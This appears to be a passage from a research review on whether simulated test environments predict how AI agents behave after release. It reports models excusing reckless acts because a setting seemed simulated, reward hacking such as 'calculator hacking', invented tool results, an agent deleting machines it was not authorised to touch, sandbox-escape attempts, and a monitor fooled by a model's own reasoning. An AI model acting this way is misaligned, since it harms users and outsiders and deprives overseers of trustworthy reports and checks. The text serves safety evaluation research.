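Perhaps the problem starts in training. Developers train agents largely in simulated environments, so an agent may learn to assume that every situation is simulated. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 situations an agent meets in training are simulated, and it later sees evidence that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If it starts from the training proportions, it should still put the chance of a simulation at about 91%. That calculation is correct, but the training proportions don't apply in deployment.

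Anthropic accepts that this may have happened and searched its training records for signs of it. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour because the setting was simulated. In most of these episodes, the model was operating a computer through its screen and the task's intended solution was unavailable. In one, the model considered paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, noted that this might be financial misuse, and went ahead because it was in a sandbox.

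If training rewarded this excuse, it should have become more common as training went on. In the computer and website tasks where Anthropic measured it, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late on. The late rates also don't match how the models behaved in the simulated hacking exercise:

| Model | Harm excused as simulated, late in training | Severely harmful runs in the hacking exercise |
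|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.089% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.074% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.14% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.21% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.022% | 33% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.1, so the excuse in training did not predict harm in the exercise. But five models with different training tasks are weak evidence. The search also found only cases in which a model stated the excuse, and an agent that took the assumption for granted might never mention it. A better test would train copies of one model on the same tasks but convince only some of them that the tasks were real.

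The evidence that flawed rewards do harm is stronger. Some of the computer-use tasks for Mythos 5.1 rewarded guessing because they began at a login screen without supplying a password. When Anthropic built a new test with the same obstacle, every released Claude model it tested tried to guess passwords in every run. Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use environments encouraged or allowed cheating, and withdrew them until it could improve them. It also recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating carried it out in 38% of runs.

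Simulated training can also teach caution. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on additional environments that reward appropriate limits, such as an impossible task where only accepting failure is rewarded. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for their shared starting point. Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of the final model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

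These added environments were presumably no more real than the rest, so training in simulation doesn't have to produce a reckless agent. A developer may not need to correct an agent's guess about what is real if it can train the agent to act well either way. Under Anthropic's written principles for Claude, as quoted by cheema, the model may say that it suspects a test, but it should act as if the consequences may be real. Anthropic now scores models on whether they take seriously harmful actions after deciding that a situation isn't real, and both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5.

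### What stated reasoning reveals about belief

Most of this evidence relies on models' stated beliefs. For Mythos 5, there are several reasons to doubt that these statements were complete. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident by itself, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1%. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about the run kept it from doing so. This might have been an honest mistake, since people who are sure of an answer also misread clues.

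The model's answers also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, that share had fallen close to zero, even though it had seen more signs that the internet was real. It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% when the researchers asked why it was going ahead at those odds.

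In 44 (19%) of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the interpretability tool found a signal inside the model that the environment was real. The tool can produce false output, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it never stated.

Testers and automated monitors therefore shouldn't use a model's stated belief to decide whether its behaviour counts. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor that looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers removed that reasoning and kept only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

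## Forecasts from simulated deployment, checked after release

What a model believes about its surroundings matters less if it behaves the same way in simulation as it does after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most direct test so far of whether a simulation can predict deployment. They used simulations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT in each of 20 ways, then counted how often it did after release.

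### From old conversations to a forecast

The method starts with conversations that people had with the previous model, which was GPT-5.2 in this case. It has five steps:

1. The researchers drew a random sample of users' messages to GPT-5.2 and kept each conversation up to and including that message.
2. They had GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI wasn't yet tracking.
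4. A grading model, GPT-5, checked each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share it flagged became the forecast, and the researchers then fixed the forecasts and the grading instructions.
5. After the release, they ran the same grader on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compared the rates.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI prohibits, such as hate speech. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing the result of a tool call. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats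 and conversations with attached files.

The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so comparing them tests the simulation but not the grader. If the grader misses half of all hate speech in both, the forecast can still match the measured outcome exactly. For the dishonesty categories, the grader also reads the model's reasoning, so both rates could be too low if that reasoning doesn't reveal the model's intentions.

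### Five categories in numbers

For hate speech, the grader flagged 17.9 of every 100,000 real replies by GPT-5.2. In the simulation, it flagged 25.1 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4, which became the forecast. The real rate after release was 39.0, so the forecast's multiplicative error was 39.0/25.1, or about 1.6. A developer who assumed that the old rate would continue would have been wrong by a factor of 2.2. The simulation correctly predicted a rise, but the actual rise was about three times as large.

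The table shows this category and four others, including some of the best and worst forecasts. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error of old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
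| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The real rate for tool results more than tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The simulation also predicted that the rate for fabricated facts would halve, but it rose.

### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may only want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. To predict this, Williams and colleagues compared a simulation of the old model with one of the new model, so that errors common to both would cancel. For hate speech, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1. Comparing against the old model's real rate instead can change the prediction. For prohibited sexual content, the forecast was 92.1, slightly above GPT-5.2's real rate of 88.7 but below its simulated rate of 100.3. The researchers therefore counted this as a forecast of a fall,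 but the real rate rose to 110.2.

They compared these predictions with OpenAI's usual tests, which cover nine categories and use difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Over three releases, the real rate of misbehavior in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

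Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had ever failed those prompts, so they couldn't show a change in either direction. This is a weakness, but without extremism the simulation's lead narrows to nine right out of ten, against seven for the difficult prompts. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. Only four of the 13 larger changes came from GPT-5.4, where the researchers had not yet seen the outcomes. The simulation got all four right and the difficult prompts got two.

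### What the correlation shows

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 as equal to one from 10 to 100. The simulation can therefore separate common from rare misbehaviour, but this is fairly easy because GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 and common problems tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

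OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates to forecast GPT-5.4's gave about the same median error.

### No overall gain over assuming no change

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the old rates. To test it, they scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies, the score is:

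−[*K*·ln(*p*) + (*N* − *K*)·ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored lower than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly higher. There was no evidence of an overall improvement (p = 0.66).

This result is also not strong evidence that the two methods are equally good, because a few common categories largely determine the average. The simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts accounts for more than its entire deficit, and its good forecast for tool results helped it almost as much as the poor one hurt it. The researchers also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this error made the old rates look better.

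They attribute the result partly to GPT-5.4 behaving much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, where a steady bias in the simulation matters more than any real change. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The 8 of 11 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only categories where the old rate was a poor forecast, and a developer can't pick those out before release.

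The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected the error in the fabricated facts rate and another in the estimates from difficult prompts.

| Version | Better than old rates | p-value | Better than difficult prompts | p-value |
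|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Only the 6 March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they did not significantly beat either alternative. The researchers say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation. The difficult prompts are also a rather weak baseline for predicting exact rates, because the researchers had only three earlier models to show how test scores relate to real rates. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent crime, so the predicted rate was 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

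### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but the actual rate more than tripled.

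After the release, the researchers could look for the cause by having GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. This gave them three rates: the forecast *f*, based on GPT-5.2's conversations, the same-model rate *s*, based on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and the real rate *r*. The error then splits into two parts:

*f*/*r* = (*f*/*s*) × (*s*/*r*)

The first part compares two simulations that differ only in the conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in user traffic. The second compares simulated and real replies by the same model in the same conversations, so it measures how much the simulated environment differs from ChatGPT. These two errors can offset each other.

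The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect one, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The simulated environment must therefore have lowered the rate of calculator hacking to an eighth or less of its real value. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. They don't identify the exact fault behind the calculator forecast. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so it is probably more sensitive to such differences than hate speech, which needs no tools.

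OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But a developer can't run this check on a new model before releasing it. Running it on the previous model would reveal general faults in the simulation but might miss one that affects only the new model's behavior.

Changes in traffic still matter. In the typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, though OpenAI was also adjusting ChatGPT's standing instructions during that time. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think sampling the most recent ones would have worked better.

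### Finding misbehaviour that nobody was tracking

The grader can only count the kinds of misbehaviour its instructions describe, so the audit is needed to find new ones. When the researchers ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during these releases. They say the audit would have allowed OpenAI to catch this behaviour before release. The result is encouraging, but one fairly common behaviour is not enough to estimate how many others the audit would miss.

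The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. Any new kind that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies would almost certainly have appeared at least ten times in the sample. The researchers concluded that no such behaviour existed, but this conclusion depends on their untested assumption that the audit always catches behaviour that appears at least ten times.

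### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside testers can't sample private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with the public WildChat dataset. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each redo the last reply in 100,000 of its conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat results correctly predicted which would behave better in deployment.

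If a forecast of 20 per 100,000 is off by a factor of 2.44, the real rate is about 8 or about 49. An outside tester could therefore tell a common problem from a very rare one, but usually couldn't tell whether a new model had improved on the last, because only six of the 20 real rates changed by more than a factor of 2.44 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Outside testers usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the dishonesty categories from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

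*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. With WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at close to its real rate, although those conversations took place more than a year before the model existed.

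Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times larger in six categories related to work by agents, such as lying about tools, than in other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the dishonesty categories, so they may have averaged the two figures differently. Poor results for agents would be unsurprising, because about two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample have at most two user messages.

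They also ranked 15 models from four companies using 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models had published Petri scores, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Petri tests for severe misbehaviour in invented scenarios, so the agreement might mean that ordinary chats reveal something about severe risks. Sheahan and Carroll point out that it might instead mean that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. Nobody could check the ranking against the other companies' private traffic, and an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge ranked the models in almost the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

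### Later forecasts for ChatGPT

OpenAI has continued to use the method in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol based on conversations with GPT-5.5. From the simulation, OpenAI predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that harmful replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI decided that the rise did not materially change the model's overall risk.

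OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 redo its own conversations to test the simulated environment. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to attribute to chance.

OpenAI's record of checking its forecasts is less complete. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with the real rates. It said it would prioritize such checks in future system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, includes no check of the GPT-5.6 forecasts in its sections on content safety and alignment. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only release discussed here for which OpenAI has reported a test of forecasts fixed before anyone saw the outcomes. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which made the forecasts, ran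 the grader and holds the private data.

### Forecasts for coding agents

OpenAI combines the method with its tool simulator to test its internal coding agents. The simulation predicted that severe misbehaviour would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. Severe misbehaviour here means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of the model, it saw increases of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files.

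This is the closest OpenAI has come to checking a forecast for agents, but it is weaker evidence than the ChatGPT study. OpenAI says only that the real increase was similar in size, and some of the recorded sessions it used came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation therefore drew on data that would not exist for a model nobody had used yet.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Severe misbehaviour appeared in 34 of Astra's simulated runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If the two models were equally likely to misbehave this severely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 5,000 comparisons. However, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol.

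Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and otherwise misbehaved as often as Sol did overall, then by the formula for evaluation awareness it must have suspected a test in about 53% of runs to produce its lower rate of misbehavior. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model stated a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Stated suspicion therefore can't explain the improvement, though unstated suspicion might explain some of it.

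Models in these simulations may sometimes suspect a test because of ordinary faults. According to a reply in an online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, models also mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in both real and simulated use.

### What old conversations cannot show

The method tests only the next reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. That result may hold for short chats, but an agent that takes over near the end of a task never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

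Old conversations also contain only the work that people gave to the old model. A more capable model will attract new kinds of request, and none of the four releases in the study involved a sudden jump in capability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that some of its staff, while using a model trained for very long tasks, saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used those failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Sessions with an earlier model would probably not have revealed such failures if that model had never worked for that long.

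Severe harms may be too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary use. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it presents the method as an addition to adversarial tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's system card appeared on 9 July 2026, two days before agents began their attack on Hugging Face. That attack was outside the scope of the forecasts, which covered only ChatGPT and internal coding work.

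AISI's tests of Astra show how much a model's behavior can depend on the situation simulated. AISI simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in scope, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, according to OpenAI. More explicit limits reduced this to 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and AISI is still studying how much that affected its actions.

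## Research programmes for more realistic test worlds

Developers can't use old conversations to test a situation no earlier model has faced, so they have to build it themselves. A funder, a developer and a group of security specialists have each described what better test worlds would need.

### Who is asking for what

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* is a call for research proposals. The foundation, a charity, wants to fund test worlds in which many agents act for different people and companies. Earlier studies used simplified games and simulated societies, which it considers useful but limited. It would like the most advanced models to interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, budgets and ways of communicating. It asks for worlds that are:

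- scalable, with a realistic number of agents and enough variety in their tools
- high-fidelity, so that they capture how advanced agents behave and don't rely on a crude abstraction
- externally valid, so that researchers can say under which deployment conditions to trust the results and under which not to
- secure, so that researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without letting it loose
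- reproducible, so that researchers can compare methods

External validity is probably the hardest of these to achieve, because the builders have to find out where their simulation stops predicting real behaviour. A simulated market might predict how agents haggle but not whether they form a cartel, and only evidence from real markets could reveal that failure. The call sets no numerical targets.

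Anthropic is changing its tests after the incidents in which its models attacked real systems. It plans to include runs of thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as specified, and groups of agents. It has already built impossible tasks outside hacking, in software engineering, data engineering and server administration. An agent can complete these only by probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. The table compares the results with those of the simulated hacking exercise.

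| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox in other technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Mythos 5.1 has the third-highest rate in the hacking exercise and the lowest in the other tasks. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the columns count different acts. Still, a developer who ran only one of these tests could easily have misjudged a model's behaviour in the other kind of work. Adding scenarios may therefore help as much as making each one more realistic.

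### The cyber-defence framework

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, including its users and attackers, and the real one. It would disappear if developers could train and test agents on a working network. The modelling gap comes from turning the network into a task for the agent.

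One source of the modelling gap is "magic" observations, which give an agent information that no real defender would have. For example, a simulator tracks which machines an attacker has compromised and can pass that list to the agent, whereas a real defender has to infer it from logs and alerts. Designers can also make the opposite mistake and reduce the network to a few numbers, which gives the agent less information than a human operator would have.

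The timing in simulators can also be unrealistic. In many of them, the attacker, the users and the defender take turns, whereas on a real network they act at once, and restoring a server may take minutes. Some attackers wait months or years after breaking in, so a test with a fixed number of steps may end before they act. The refund test has a similar weakness, because nothing in the simulated shop changes while the agent thinks. In a real shop, the warehouse might pack the order after the agent looks it up but before the agent cancels it.

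Hicks and colleagues wrote the framework for agents that learn by trial and error and usually choose from a fixed list of actions. Some of their advice, such as hiding invalid actions from the agent, makes little sense for a language model that can type any command, but the distinction between the two gaps still applies.

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a similar distinction in ordinary software development. The computer scientist Ion Stoica told a conference about a coding agent that made a simple database about six times faster. The agent had stopped storing data and instead calculated the expected answers from a pattern in the test values. Nobody had specified that the database must keep what users give it, an omission Stoica and colleagues call a requirement gap. The predictable test values were a model gap, a difference between test conditions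 and real use. Less predictable values would have exposed this agent, but testers have to suspect the problem before they think to use such values.

### Consistent state over long runs

A simulator for runs of thousands of turns must almost never contradict itself. If errors are independent, keeping 95% of 1,000-call runs free of any error that affects the outcome means making such an error only about once in 19,500 calls. The best simulators in the component tests differed from the real tools about once in 17 calls, although many of those differences were probably harmless.

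Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, survey ways to build such environments. They see room for a better balance between coded environments, which are reliable, and environments generated by a neural network, which can be extended almost without limit. Among other directions, they recommend combining the two in neural-symbolic environments. For example, a simulated shop could use ordinary code to track orders, stock and balances, and a language model to write the courier's emails.

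Testers could check a simulator of a software system by sending the same 1,000 commands to it and to an isolated copy of the real system, then comparing the replies and the final records. The simulator would pass if the two matched on every fact that a later command depends on. Testers can do this only for software they can obtain, so they would have to assume that the simulator is about as accurate for other software.

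### Believable people and organisations

A simulated company needs customers, colleagues, managers and outsiders who behave plausibly, but simulated customers tend to be too polite and too forthcoming. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) describes a model trained to play customers with given profiles. The researchers measured whether the simulated customers resembled real callers in style, stayed in character, and exposed weaknesses in a fixed customer-service agent.

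A language model did most of the scoring. People checked 500 examples for each measure, and their agreement with the model was fairly good, at least 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But for some measures, the researchers used the same scoring instructions to train the simulator, so it may have learned to score well without becoming as lifelike as its scores suggest. A simulator could also expose many weaknesses without being realistic, for example by playing an absurdly difficult customer.

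For networks, Hicks and colleagues recommend basing the simulated users on real logs and including harmless oddities that look like attacks. They also want simulated attackers to vary their behaviour and change strategy, because a defender trained against one fixed opponent may fail against another. They suggest that language models could play both the users and the attackers.

A stronger test would run the same agent with simulated and real people and compare its failures as well as its success rate. The results would have to match within each group of customers, since the earlier trials showed that averages can hide differences between groups. Simulated organisations are harder to check because a tester can't recruit 400 companies as easily as 400 people.

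### A simulated internet

Developers who cut off live internet access need a substitute. For its hacking exercise, Anthropic simulated the parts of the internet that mattered in the incidents, including a package registry, outside companies' services and people who review code. Anthropic is unsure how realistic the simulation is. The automated auditor improvises the simulated internet while trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the harm rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Anthropic also doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear authorisation arise in deployment.

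A more robust version might run real registry software in isolation, serve saved copies of websites and use language models only to simulate people. It would have to withstand close inspection, since a model may spend a long time testing whether the internet is real, as Anthropic's research model did.

Models sometimes mistake even the real internet for a simulation, so builders can't expect them to accept every simulated page as real. Builders could instead aim to match the real internet's score, which was 79% when copies of Mythos 5 judged the tool results from its incident one at a time. If the same model gave simulated results a similar score, the pages and replies would at least look right individually. Builders could also check whether the model still can't tell the difference after hundreds of requests, when contradictions between pages start to show.

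### Many interacting agents

Li and colleagues find that existing environments are poorly suited to testing groups of agents. Part of the problem is size, since 1,000 agents can form 499,500 pairs. Tests of single agents would also miss the kind of cooperation seen in the attack on Hugging Face.

The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests using distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, as stand-ins for full-size models because they need less compute. It also wants shared infrastructure for logging what many agents do and for connecting different test worlds. Researchers could check the stand-ins by running the same scenario with 20 full-size agents and with 20 distilled ones, then comparing how often each group colluded or spread a false belief. Similar results with 20 agents don't guarantee similar results with 1,000, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison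 with groups of several sizes to see whether the difference grows.

Researchers would also need many runs to rule out rare collusion, because agents that influence one another provide only about one independent observation per run, however many take part.

### Measurements to check simulators against

Li and colleagues report that researchers have established ways to check whether an environment is correct, but have done much less work on measuring its fidelity. Hicks and colleagues recommend checking a simple simulator against emulation, meaning real software on virtual machines, or against data from the real network. Their example is NASimEmu, whose simulator and emulator share an interface, so researchers can check simulated attacks against emulated ones. Hicks and colleagues also warn against building a simulator of medium detail from scratch, because it can be complicated and still get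 the real network's behaviour wrong.

The UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, has supported a series of increasingly realistic cyber-defence environments, from an abstract simulation to a system with virtual machines and physical hardware. One aim was to train an agent in a simulator called PrimAITE and move it to the most realistic environment, PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that this transfer had some success but took a lot of engineering work.

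Even an emulated network has no real staff or attackers, so researchers can use it to check how a simulator models software but not how it models people. To meet the foundation's standard for external validity, they would have to publish the simulator's errors under each set of conditions, including those where it fails. They could then test whether those errors predict its performance on a new task, as Zhan and colleagues did with smart lights.

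### Usage data that outsiders can share

Researchers outside the large developers have little data on how people use agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants principled ways to build test worlds from deployment data and check them against that data. Williams and colleagues showed with WildChat that public conversations can partly replace private ones, but no comparable result exists for long agent sessions.

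Agent sessions are harder to publish than chats. A coding session can contain a company's source code, passwords and customers' names, and removing them may break the task. A developer could run outsiders' tests on its private sessions and release only the totals. Another option is to recruit volunteers who agree to publish their sessions, though they might avoid sensitive work.

Either method would succeed if outsiders could forecast an agent's misbehaviour about as well as the developer can, and if specialists tried and failed to identify the users. The second condition matters because publication can't be undone.

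### Can better simulators close the gap?

Many researchers building these worlds expect better engineering to remove much of the gap between simulated and real environments. Li and colleagues point out that real interaction is often too expensive, dangerous or intrusive, and that nobody can reset the real world to repeat a test. Hicks and colleagues consider high-fidelity copies of networks feasible because suitable software is widely available. OpenAI's finding that its simulated environment caused most of the largest forecast errors also supports this view.

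Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, favour real environments that behave predictably. The authors work for Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. They argue that websites and apps suit people, who can tolerate shuffled search results or a slow page, but that such variation ruins long tasks for agents. If each step of a purchase has a 90% chance of getting a correct response from the environment, all six steps go right only 53% of the time. They would prefer services that meet four conditions:

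- The same request gives a consistent answer within a stated period.
- Results appear in order of relevance, without deliberate shuffling.
- An independent source can confirm each result, such as whether an item is in stock.
- Every reply arrives within a stated time.

The calculation assumes independent steps and no retries. If the agent could detect each failure and try once more with the same odds, its chance of completing the six steps would rise from 53% to 94%. Ding and Wang reply that retries only reduce the problem, because an agent is limited in how many requests it can make.

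Ding and Wang object that simulation lacks an outside check. A model can produce unlimited text, but more text doesn't show which of it is true, and a model that imitates human descriptions inherits human categories. By the same reasoning, a simulated shop contains only the problems that its designers or its language model could imagine. A real purchase has an outside check, which is whether the parcel arrives. Ding and Wang predict that real, predictable and commercially self-sustaining environments will beat pure simulation on measures such as how much data a model needs to learn. They propose experiments to test this and list results that would make them withdraw the claim.

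The argument mainly concerns training more capable models, so it would need more support to apply to safety testing. A real purchase spends real money, which brings back the testers' original dilemma. A predictable service is also a poor test for an agent that will later work on unpredictable ones. The best answer is Ding and Wang's proposal to redesign the services, so that agents would face the same conditions in testing and in use. Alibaba would be well placed to sell such services, although the paper describes its position as independent of any platform.

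Anthropic uses simulations heavily but doubts that they will always be enough. It warns that more capable models may evade its monitors or behave better when they recognise a test, and that their actions may eventually become too sophisticated to simulate realistically. For example, if an agent invents a new kind of attack, a language model simulating the target has to predict whether it would work. Testers can avoid this problem for attacks on software by running the real software in isolation, but they can't do the same with a stock market or a government department.

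Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on pre-release tests alone. It added live monitors after the incidents, and it reviews nearly all of its agents' internal work once that work is done. It also supports slowing the development of the most advanced models, partly to give safety research time to catch up.

### Limited release

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes a simulated test with 16 categories of risk, but notes that such environments can't fully reproduce ambiguity, unreliable tools or the conflict between finishing a task and staying safe. It proposes three further stages. Testers would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, then move selected scenarios to isolated versions of real applications. Finally, they would test the agent in limited, monitored real work, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences.

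A shop could let its agent handle 20 refunds a day, with a clerk approving each payment. The agent would encounter real customers and real faults that nobody had thought to simulate. OpenAI's staff found new kinds of failure this way when they used the company's model for very long tasks.

Supervised work is slow, though. At 20 refunds a day, 2,000 refunds would take 100 days, and even if the agent made no mistakes, testers could rule out only failure rates above 0.15%. An agent might also behave better because it knows a clerk is checking. Supporters can answer that the clerk can block a harmful payment and still see what the agent tried to do. That works only if the clerk recognises the harmful action, which is harder with a long series of computer commands than with a refund.

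Limited release makes most sense where the worst possible mistake is small and reversible. It is a poor way to find out whether an agent will attack outsiders, because a single failure could do the damage the test is meant to prevent. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* treats limited release as the last stage, after simulation, so the two approaches are compatible.

### What official rules require

The European Union's code of practice is the most specific official text here. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover about 5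 to 15 companies.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In general, a test has internal validity if its result reflects what it was meant to measure, and external validity if the result also holds outside the test. The chapter's appendix on evaluations doesn't prescribe a method for showing external validity or set an acceptable error.

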